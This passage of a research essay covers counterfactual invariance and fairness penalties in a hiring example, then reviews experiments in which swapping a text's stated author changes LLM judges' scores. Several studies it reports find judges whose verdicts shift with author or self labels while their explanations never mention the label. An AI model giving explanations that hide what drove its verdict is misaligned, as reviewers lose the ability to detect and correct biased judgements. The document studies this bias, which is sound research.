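Suppose the company receives equal numbers of applications from domestic and foreign graduates, and 60% of the domestic group and 40% of the foreign group are qualified. Suppose also that this difference comes only from who chose to apply, and that the country of study has no effect on whether someone is qualified. A perfect predictor selects exactly the qualified applicants. If an applicant's degree had come from the other country, she would have been just as qualified, and the predictor would have made the same decision. The predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it selects 60% of domestic applicants and 40% of foreign ones.

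Now force the model to select the same share s of both groups. It must make mistakes on at least |0.6 − s| of the domestic group and |s − 0.4| of the foreign group. Since the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least

½ (|0.6 − s| + |s − 0.4|) ≥ ½ × 0.2 = 0.1.

With 100 people in each group and s at 50%, for example, the model must reject at least ten qualified domestic graduates and accept at least ten unqualified foreign ones, for a total of at least 20 mistakes among 200 people. No other value of s produces fewer mistakes. Forcing equal shares therefore misclassifies at least 10% of all applicants, even though the original predictor already treated them alike.

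But if biased recruiters shortlisted 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and the groups are equally qualified, the right target is to shortlist equal shares of both.

### Passing the test while changing every result

In the next example, each applicant has a 50% chance of being skilled, regardless of where she studied. A predictor selects the skilled domestic graduates and the unskilled foreign ones. It selects half of the domestic graduates and half of the foreign ones, so its output is independent of Z and the marginal penalty is zero. Yet if every applicant's degree came from the other country and her skill stayed the same, every result would flip.

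This predictor fails equalised odds, because it selects all the skilled people in one group and none in the other. A slightly more complex predictor passes both tests. It selects skilled domestic graduates whose files arrived on an even date and skilled foreign graduates whose files arrived on an odd date. If even and odd dates are equally common and unrelated to skill or origin, the predictor selects half of the skilled applicants in each group and none of the unskilled. But every skilled applicant's result still depends on the country of her degree.

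Veitch and colleagues acknowledged that their patterns are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no model's results would change if the surface feature were different.

Suppose a model selects half of the applicants with domestic degrees and half of those with foreign degrees. Perhaps half of all applicants would succeed with either degree and the other half with neither, or perhaps half would succeed only with a domestic degree and the other half only with a foreign one. Both populations produce the same selection rates, as does any mixture of them, so the share of applicants whose result depends on their degree could be anything from 0% to 100%.

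Fawkes and Evans also show that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, those with counterfactual invariance have measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random from this set would have no chance of being invariant. Developers don't pick models at random, so the result doesn't rule out achieving invariance, but it is a reason not to infer invariance from independence alone.

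The predictors above work only because their effects cancel exactly. Causal researchers often rule out such cancellations by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure. The assumption may be reasonable for data that nobody arranged, but it is less safe for a model trained to reduce a penalty to zero, because training can do that by making one trace of the degree's origin offset another.

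Unlike someone who sees only past decisions, the company can alter an application and run the model again. That would quickly expose both predictors, but it would not show whether the altered application is the one the applicant would have sent.

### How the penalties performed

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties in 2021 on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. The model had to predict whether an Amazon clothing review came with a high star rating. For each review, they randomly chose one of two meaningless suffixes and attached it to common words such as "the". They then selected training reviews so that the suffix correlated with the rating, and counted how many predictions changed when they swapped the suffixes.

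Reviewers write their text to explain their rating, so the rating causes the text, and the conditional penalty matches this causal direction. The conditional penalty cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and reduced accuracy when it was strong enough to help.

The wrong penalty can also increase the sensitivity it is meant to reduce. In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product was listed as clothing, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. Here too the outcome causes the text, and the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

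Even the right penalty can be too strong. In one experiment, a model trained with the conditional penalty had to decide whether two sentences contradicted each other without relying on words such as "not". The penalty greatly improved accuracy in the group where the model had done worst, but at very high strength it made the model give the same answer to every pair.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from different sites. Positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the pattern was reversed during testing. The paper reports accuracy on the combination of source and outcome that each model handled worst. Across three datasets, ordinary training averaged 57% and a method based on MMD averaged 58%. Discarding training examples until the source no longer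 predicted the outcome averaged 65%.

The company could do the same. Suppose it has files for 100 domestic and 100 foreign graduates, and it shortlisted 60 of the domestic graduates and 40 of the foreign ones. If it keeps 40 shortlisted and 40 rejected applicants from each group, it loses 40 files, and origin no longer predicts the decision in the remaining 160. Balancing the files this way would not correct any wrongful rejections among them. The company also has to know in advance that origin is the feature to balance.

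### Counterfactual fairness

Research on discrimination had already compared a person with her counterfactual self. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a prediction fair to an individual if, given everything known about her, its distribution would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. Fawkes and Evans show that this requirement is equivalent to counterfactual invariance for a model that computes its answer from X.

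Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let U be a driver's aggression, A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and X = U + A be the driver's preference for red cars. Accidents depend only on U.

Two equally aggressive drivers with U = 2 then have X = 3 and X = 2, so an insurer that sets prices by X alone charges the first driver more. An insurer that also knows A can compute X − A, which is 2 for both. Hiding the group from the model therefore creates an unfairness that using the group would remove. The same could happen to the company if foreign universities gave lower marks for the same work. A model would need to know where the marks came from to correct them.

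To compute a counterfactual, Kusner and colleagues first use the observed data to infer the hidden background factors. They then change the group and work out what else would follow. For a driver with X = 3 and A = 1, they infer U = 2, set A to 0, and get a counterfactual X of 2. This calculation relies on the equation X = U + A, which the analyst has to supply.

A simpler way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only information that the feature does not affect. Fawkes and Evans prove that this is the only way for almost all discrete causal models. Subtracting A works for the insurer only because the size of the shift is known and the same for everyone. If the degree's origin influences everything in an application, usually the only invariant model is one that gives every applicant the same answer.

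Anthis and Veitch (2023) extend the link between causes and fairness criteria in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They find that counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity if a protected feature distorts the recorded outcomes, with equalised odds if the outcome affects who enters the data, and with calibration if the predictors affect who enters. Calibration here means that the people a model selects turn out to be qualified equally often in each group. These matches assume faithfulness, so they don't contradict the result of Fawkes and Evans.

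Anthis and Veitch also propose a simple method for purely spurious associations. They train a model that sees the feature, run it on each case once for every value the feature can take, and average the answers, weighted by group size. In a test on income data with deliberately distorted labels, this lowered accuracy on the distorted data from 82.8% to 77.0% but raised it on clean data from 80.3% to 82.0%.

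In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that causal modeling adds little, because anyone can easily modify a model with equal selection rates to make it counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who also worked on the 2017 paper, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and gives a counterexample in which a predictor scores people relative to their own group.

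At the company, such a predictor might select the top half of domestic graduates and the top half of foreign graduates, so the selection rates would be equal. But a woman who ranks above 80% of foreign graduates would get the same score in both worlds only if she would also have ranked above 80% of domestic graduates. Even an experiment that sent people to study in randomly chosen countries could not show whether she would have, because each person would still study in only one country.

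People may also disagree about which counterfactual to consider. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant named Bob and ask what it would mean for him to be White. Would he have White parents, and would they have raised him in the same neighbourhood? Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, stress that someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. A different degree is easier to imagine than a different race, but the company still has to decide whether the woman from Lyon would have had the same internship.

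When the data don't determine the answer, an analyst can try to narrow it down. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate a range of values that fit both the data and the available causal knowledge. They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They separated the direct effects of race, age and sex from effects that pass through a criminal record and from associations due to common causes. The difference in scores for African-American defendants appeared as an association due to common causes, while older age lowered scores directly.

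### What complete invariance throws away

A model that ignores every effect of a feature may also lose information the principal wants it to use. Suppose half of all applicants are skilled and half have domestic degrees, with no connection between the two. Every skilled domestic graduate wins a national prize, and nobody else does. The prize proves its holder is skilled, but an invariant model can't use it, because the holder would not have won it with a foreign degree.

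If the application contains nothing else, the best invariant model gives everyone the same answer and is right half the time. A model that selects the prizewinners and rejects everyone else is right 75% of the time. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that the best invariant model is not always the safest choice when the link between Z and Y may change. They also show that it is the safest choice if the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold.

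The prize-based model misjudges only skilled foreign graduates, so the company may not want it either. It might accept the prize as proof of skill and give everyone else a test. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of counterfactual fairness that allow some effects of a feature and forbid others. The company could let the model count a missing statistics course, even if the applicant missed it because she studied abroad, but forbid it to count the university's name. This is one way to make selective invariance precise, but the company has to specify which effects are acceptable.

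Training for invariance can also make a model ignore changes that matter, as Dong and Qin (2026) found in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*. They used neural networks to look for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a group of points. Attaching a new cluster of points by a single link provably leaves the correct choice among the original links unchanged, but attaching it by two links may change that choice. Dong and Qin could therefore calculate the right answer in both cases without relying on human judgement.

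Before invariance training, the model wrongly changed its answer in 2.91% of the single-link cases. Three training methods reduced this to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the model also partly learned to ignore all attachments. When a two-link attachment did change the correct answer, the model's response rate at the affected link fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

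The researchers would have missed the damage if they had used only a more convenient test, which changed a cost inside the original group instead of attaching anything. The model still responded to those changes about 99.5% of the time. The company would therefore need to test a screener with foreign degrees that really lack a required course, as well as with unrelated changes such as a lower test score. These experiments used small artificial graphs, so the size of the loss may be quite different for text.

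Dong and Qin avoided this loss by taking the model without invariance training and running it separately on each part of the graph that could not affect the others. This removed every wrong change they had observed and kept the model's responses to real changes. It worked because they already knew which parts could affect which answers.

### Whether more data can supply the causal structure

A learner might try to discover this structure by comparing several environments, such as the company's offices. If test scores predict good work equally well in every office but the penalty for a foreign degree varies, the learner could keep the stable relation and drop the unstable one.

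*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible. In one of the paper's models, if the spurious features relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment, even unlimited data can't identify the stable part. A few very different offices can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take an impractical amount of computation, although this result rests on an unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard.

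Their experiments also tested the effect of more varied training environments, using images of coloured digits where colour was the misleading clue. The added variety raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 61% to 84% for a method designed to find stable relations. Ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%.

But a stable relation is not necessarily one the principal wants. If every office penalises foreign degrees equally, the penalty is stable and the learner will keep it. If some offices give statistics courses more weight than others do, the learner may drop a criterion that the company considers legitimate.

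Two other recent papers give conditions under which data can determine counterfactuals themselves. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, ordinary data and data from two additional environments are enough. Another common assumption is that hidden factors always push a result in the same direction. In Silva's example, an assumption of this kind would settle the question by keeping each person's rank the same in both worlds. Many physical systems violate the assumption, and without a replacement the counterfactuals are ambiguous again. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives weaker conditions that are still sufficient.

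These results replace one assumption with another, and it may be impossible to test either by experiment. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) argues that untestable counterfactual assumptions rest on an arbitrary choice. It offers a way to state them separately from the rest of a causal model, so that a reader can see which part of a conclusion comes from the data.

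An analyst must therefore supply both the feature and the causal structure. Tan and colleagues advise doing this before collecting any data, because an unrecorded common cause is hard to correct for afterwards. The company would have to name the degree's origin as the feature and say whether the model should predict skill or recruiters' decisions. It would also have to explain how the 60–40 gap arose and decide which effects of studying abroad may still influence the prediction. Its files could prove some of these statements wrong. For instance, if they showed that the entrance test favoured people who had studied in Britain, the company could no longer treat the test score as unaffected by a foreign degree.

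## Experiments that swap the stated author of a text

An experimenter can change the stated author of a text without changing the text itself, for example by renaming a file from "essay_from_Sergey" to "essay_from_Claude". If an LLM evaluator then scores the two files differently, the cause is either the name or chance, and repeating the request many times shows how much the scores vary by chance. The country where an applicant studied is harder to change on its own, because much of the rest of her application would have been different too, and nobody can be sure how.

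A provenance label states who or what produced a text. Experimenters hold the text fixed, change only this label and compare the verdicts. This measures the effect of being told that Claude, for example, wrote the text, but not the effect of Claude actually writing it, because Claude would have used different words.

### One document under six filenames

By 2026, leading economics journals had begun using an AI tool to check papers before publication. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested whether a document's filename affects how current models rate its writing. He used four unpublished texts of his own: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer and an excerpt from a popular book. He picked them partly because they weren't very good, which left room for scores to rise.

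The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Popov asked each for a score from 0 to 10 with no explanation. The filename was either "Document" or "Document" followed by "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all.

As his main test, registered in advance, Popov compared the three AI filenames with the plain one and Sergey's. On average, the AI names changed the score by −0.09 points for Sol, +0.12 for Sonnet and −0.20 for Argon. These effects are small on a ten-point scale, although the judges' scores covered less than half of it, from 2.5 to 6.8.

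Sonnet seems to favour AI authors, but the baseline explains this. The comparison averages the plain file with Sergey's, and all three judges scored the plain file lower. Popov's published contrasts contain enough information to work out how each name changed the score relative to the plain file:

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | AI from the judge's own company | AI from rival companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
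| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Sonnet scored documents higher with any name on them than with none, and its average score for the three AI names was the same as its score for Sergey. Compared with Sergey alone, an AI name lowered a document's score by 0.15 points with Sol and 0.25 with Argon.

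The filename mattered more within single documents. For the book excerpt, the gap between the best and worst filename was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet. Sonnet's gap was 44% of the difference between its average scores for the best and worst of the four texts.

### How opposite shifts cancel

Argon appears to treat Chen and Sergey almost alike, with Chen scoring 0.05 points lower on average. But the difference depended on the document. Chen's name was worth 0.24 points more than Sergey's on the exam answer and 0.01 more on the chess overview, but 0.11 less on the assignment and 0.35 less on the book excerpt. The average is

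(0.24 + 0.01 − 0.11 − 0.35) / 4 ≈ −0.05.

The average difference is about 0.18 points when signs are ignored, more than three times the signed average. An auditor who checked only the signed average would find very little, and correcting for it would hardly help. Adding 0.05 points to every file from Chen would still leave the book excerpt with a loss of 0.30 points and would increase the exam answer's unearned bonus to 0.29.

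Popov therefore split the label effects into two parts. Suppose label *l* shifts the score of document *d* by

b(l, d) = p(l) + c(l, d),

where p(l) is the label's average effect across documents and c(l, d) is the departure from that average on this document. The persistent share of the bias is

Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(c)).

For Sonnet, the persistent part had a standard deviation of 0.11 points and the other part 0.22, so the persistent part accounted for about 0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²), or 20%, of the variance. Popov's figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 19%, compared with 57% for Sol and 62% for Argon.

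Four documents are too few to estimate these shares precisely, and the interval for Sonnet ran from about 10% to 88%. Popov then had a model from each of the three companies write a text for each of 30 briefs, on subjects from Brexit to a parking appeal. He added two filenames, one ending in "v2" and one naming Catherine, and collected 25,920 scores of the 90 texts. The persistent shares hardly changed, at 64% for Sol, 18% for Sonnet and 63% for Argon, but Sonnet's interval narrowed to between 13% and 26%.

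Popov concludes that the document-specific part of the label bias is often larger than the persistent part. His figures support this for Sonnet, but the persistent part is larger for Sol and Argon. Even for those two, anyone who looked only at averages would miss more than a third of the label bias.

On these AI-written texts, all three judges scored AI names lower than human ones, by 0.11 to 0.13 points.

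How a label reaches the judge may matter as much as its wording. Popov contacted the models through a service that strips filenames, so he put the filenames in the prompt. In a side test with Sonnet and the exam answer, Claude's name raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25. When he repeated the test through a different Claude set-up, still with the text in the prompt, the scores were 5.57 without the name and 5.58 with it. When he uploaded real files, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. The test covered only one model and one document, but it suggests that a deployer should test its evaluator through the same software it uses for real work.

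### Labels that change the question

In Popov's results, a name raises one document's score and lowers another's, possibly because the judge compares the text with what it expects from that author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral.

The four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, including vaccination, healthcare and wars. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings in total. In one condition the prompt named no source, and in the others it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

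When the source was hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Naming China as the author's country lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 3 for o3-mini. It fell by 4.5 points for Mistral, which could have been due to chance.

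In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the stated author was "a person", and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the stated author became "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't fit the American system.

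Germani and Spitale picked these cases as illustrations, and a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its rating. But the results by topic also support their suggestion that the models were judging whether a view fitted its supposed author. Chinese authorship had no visible effect on agreement with environmental statements, and it slightly raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with statements on the war in Gaza. A general bias against Chinese authors would not produce this pattern.

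If so, the models were answering a different question from the one in the prompt. Perhaps few people in China publicly support Taiwanese independence, but that doesn't affect whether the argument for it is sound.

In this experiment, saying only that a person or a language model had written the text had a much smaller effect, with average shifts of under one percentage point.

### A preference that people share

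People also react to AI labels. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, showed 40 people answers to health questions and asked them to rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. Health professionals had written half of the answers and GPT-4o the other half, and either kind could carry a human or an AI label. Average trust was as follows:

| Actual writer | Human label | AI label |
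|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The participants trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' answers, but they trusted any answer less when it was labeled as AI-written. Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed both tendencies.

The researchers also replaced the label with a meaningless tag. The models' trust in the answers was then closer to its level under the human label than under the AI label, so the effect seems to come mainly from the AI label lowering trust.

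Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI", so the AI label may have prompted them to read more carefully. In the open models, Sun and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token feeds into the next step of the calculation. Tokens in the label received more attention on average than tokens in the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the label caused the score. The meaningless tag often received the most attention of all, but it didn't lower trust as the AI label did.

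Much larger effects appear when a judge has to choose between two labelled texts. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some correct labels and some reversed labels. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

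| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models leaned towards the version with the human label. The correct labels named Queneau, whose fame might have contributed to the effect, but it was about as large with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". It also persisted when the AI label included the phrase "award-winning AI". In a larger experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them, and reversing the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

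These figures are compatible with Popov's shifts of a tenth or two of a point. Suppose a judge would score two passages 5.00 and 5.05 without labels. A penalty of 0.1 on the better passage is a small change in its score, but it lowers the score to 4.95 and reverses the choice. Swapping the labels moves the penalty to the other passage, so the gap between the scores changes by 0.2. Haverals and Martin's judges were also older models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

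One of the styles is the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. The translation of Queneau follows it, while GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with reversed labels, while people's choices of it fell from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people kept applying the rule while the models were more lenient toward whichever text was labeled as human-written.

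### What the explanations leave out

The models in the larger *Exercises in Style* experiment also briefly explained their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct author labels and once with the labels reversed. In 32.5% of the pairs, the model changed its choice, and its reasons changed to match. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien words when they were labelled as his, and found the same words excessive when they were labelled as GPT-4's. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, the model used that argument to favour opposite passages in 30% of pairs. When both discussed clarity, it did so in only 9%.

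The models chose first and explained afterwards, so it isn't surprising that their reasons fit their choices. But someone who reads only one of the two explanations sees a sensible argument about style and has no reason to suspect that the label affected the choice.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often AI judges mention a label that has influenced them. They gave six models pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, with a sentence about the source of each text, and then swapped the two sentences.

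The *verdict shift rate* measures the effect of the swap. If the labels are *a* and *b*, it is

P(choose text 1 | text 1 has a, text 2 has b) − P(choose text 1 | text 1 has b, text 2 has a).

An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the underlying rates for one case. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as written by an "expert" and the second as written by an "unknown source", and 44% of the time with the labels swapped, a difference of 18 percentage points. Both papers describe this measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but it is a net difference, so flips in opposite directions cancel. At least 18 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and perhaps more.

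The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of explanations that mention the label. The next table gives both measures for the short stories when the two labels were "human" and "language model". Positive shifts favour the human label.

| Judge | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
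| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% |

At least 45 of Gemma's 100 verdicts depended on which text had the human label, but its explanations almost never mentioned this. An honest judge wouldn't need to mention the label every time, because many verdicts would have been the same without it.

With other labels, whether a model mentioned the label was an unreliable sign of whether it affected the model's judgement. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points towards the one labelled as written in 2025 rather than 1950, but it never mentioned the date. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping that label moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the models.

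All six models are now old. Each condition had only 100 pairs, so a single shift of 6 or 7 points could be chance, but all six leaned towards the human label on the stories, which is stronger evidence. Popov asked his judges only for a number, so his experiments can't show whether current models would mention the filename.

### A judge's own name and its own style

A judge can favour its own work because a label names the judge as the author, or because the text is in the judge's style. Researchers call both effects self-preference, but hiding the label removes only the first.

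In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored one another's blog posts under true and false model names. The name "Claude" raised scores from all three judges, including Claude. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself, but it may only have been responding to the name's reputation, as the other judges may have been.

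In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed both the model names and the writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. None of the models had written any of the sentences, so the selections contained none of their own prose. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

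Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores, mostly for reasons other than bias. Kimi K2.6, for example, preferred its own selections by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

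They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled as its own and did not change the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's and did not raise the others.

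Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals and found a smaller effect, 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "your own" label raised the proposals' novelty scores but lowered their feasibility scores, so it did not simply make the judges more generous.

Style matters again when the models write whole texts. For his 90 AI-written texts, Popov estimated each judge's strictness and each writer's quality from the pairs in which judge and writer came from different companies. From these estimates, he predicted how each judge would score its own company's texts under the plain filename. Argon scored them 0.55 points higher than predicted and Sol 0.34 higher, while Sonnet scored them 0.28 lower. The company's own name had much less influence. Compared with rival AI names, it added 0.16 points to Argon's scores for its own company's texts and about 0.02 to the other two judges'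 scores.

So a deployer that hid every filename would still have a judge that favours its own company's prose or, in Sonnet's case, marks it down. It is hard to say whether this is a mistake without an independent measure of quality, because a model that writes to its own standard of good prose will naturally produce texts that score well by that standard.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used tasks with known answers to find cases in which a judge favoured its own answer over a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model and asked the judge to choose again. If it still favoured the poor answer, it was probably just bad at that kind of question.

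Across 16 models, this uncertainty accounted for an average of about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On a set of everyday requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being the better one, and that figure fell by only 7 points when another model had written the inferior answer. The amount that uncertainty did not explain varied by model, and for Gemma 2 9B it was 23 of 44 points.

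Disguising the style of answers doesn't reliably stop a model judge from preferring its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced this self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between two answers. A judge may therefore recognise its own work by its content as well as its wording.

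### When a label is good evidence

A judge may be right to give more credit to an expert. Experts usually know more, so a reader who can't check a medical answer has good reason to ask who wrote it.

Suppose a judge wants to estimate how good an answer is. Let t be the quality that the text appears to have, and m the average quality of answers from that kind of source. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best estimate is

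w × t + (1 − w) × m,

where w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the judge can assess the text more reliably. Say that experts' answers average 8 out of 10, anonymous ones average 6, and this answer looks like a 7. If w is 0.5, the judge should give it 7.5 with an expert label and 6.5 with an anonymous one. If the judge can check everything, w is 1 and the answer gets 7 either way.

By this standard, a label should matter less as the content becomes easier to check. The two sets of pairs that Marioriyad and colleagues used loosely fit this, since labels had more effect on average for stories than for factual answers. The lipogram rule is easy for a person to check by looking for the letter "e", but it was hard for language models of that generation, which were notoriously bad at counting letters. The models might therefore have been right to rely on a label, though a deployer would do better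 to count the letters with a simple program.

The label must also shift ratings in the direction the evidence supports. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, both people and models trusted the AI-written answers more once the labels were set aside, so a judge that relied on its own ratings would have rated AI-labelled answers higher, not lower. But trust isn't the same as medical accuracy, so this can't settle whether the lower ratings were unjustified.

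A label can be good evidence about something the principal didn't ask the model to judge. Suppose the company that screens job applicants receives an essay labelled as the work of an AI. If the company wants text for its website, it may care only how good the essay is, and the label should make no difference. If the essay is an applicant's writing sample, the label matters a great deal, because the company wants to know how well she writes. Whether a shift in the score is an error therefore depends on what the principal wanted the model to judge. Popov asked about the quality of the writing, and a filename has no obvious bearing on that. Sun and colleagues asked how far to trust health advice, where the source could reasonably count.

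At another stage, the company may also add points for a relevant qualification. If the model has already scored the expert's essay more generously, the applicant gets credit twice for the same expertise.

Leaving the label out of the explanation is a problem in all of these cases. If the explanation mentions only clarity and depth, a reviewer can't tell that the label affected the score, and so won't catch the error when the label should not count. Even when it should count, the reviewer needs to know how much of the score depends on it, especially if the label later turns out to be false and the verdict has to be reconsidered.

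### What label swaps cannot show

Swapping the stated author of a text can show that the label changed the score, but not which score was right. For example, all three judges in Popov's first experiment gave a file a lower score without a label than with Sergey's name on it, and either score could be the more accurate one. Deleting every label therefore makes treatment consistent, which may be all the principal wants, but doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate.

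These experiments also don't show where the models learned to react to labels. Haverals and Martin suggest that training texts often mention AI alongside criticism, and that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people. Sun and colleagues also warn that training on human preferences may pass on human shortcuts. Both ideas are plausible, but both teams tested only finished models. Researchers would have to run the same swaps on copies of one model saved at different stages of training to trace the origin.

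The practical harm also depends on how often real inputs carry labels. Chae and colleagues note that in ordinary use, information about the author is often implicit or missing. That may change, since Popov points out that European Union law now requires AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. But a mark affects the judge only if the software passes it on, and the service Popov used removed even the filenames. To find out which labels reach its model, a deployer would have to look at the exact text the model receives. In job applications and academic papers, a label is more likely to be the name of a university or an employer than the word "human" or "AI".

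## Audits of credentials and affiliation in peer review and hiring

Readers have more reason to consider a university's name than a filename, because universities select their students and staff, and some have better laboratories than others. Researchers have inserted university names into whole papers and job applications to test whether they change a model's assessment. The method comes from résumé experiments on human employers, such as Oreopoulos's in Canada, but it is easier to use on models. A model that handles each request separately can't detect that it has received the same résumé 50 times under different names, as an employer would.

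### The same paper from Harvard and Bridgewater State

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, simulated peer review with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They removed the authors' names from ten recent articles in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. GPT-4o mini could still tell who wrote six of them, because earlier versions of the articles or press coverage had been in its training data, so the researchers changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

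They then gave each paper an invented author at Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus. Bridgewater State and Stanislaus are in the same states as Harvard and Stanford, respectively, but neither is among the nationally ranked research universities. The model judged every combination of ten papers, 40 names and four universities 50 times. In separate requests, it acted as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. The table shows how its judgements changed when the author came from one of the two low-prestige universities.

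| Judgement | Effect of a low-prestige university |
|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | −1.0% |
| Editor's decision to reject without review | +0.02 percentage points (could be chance) |
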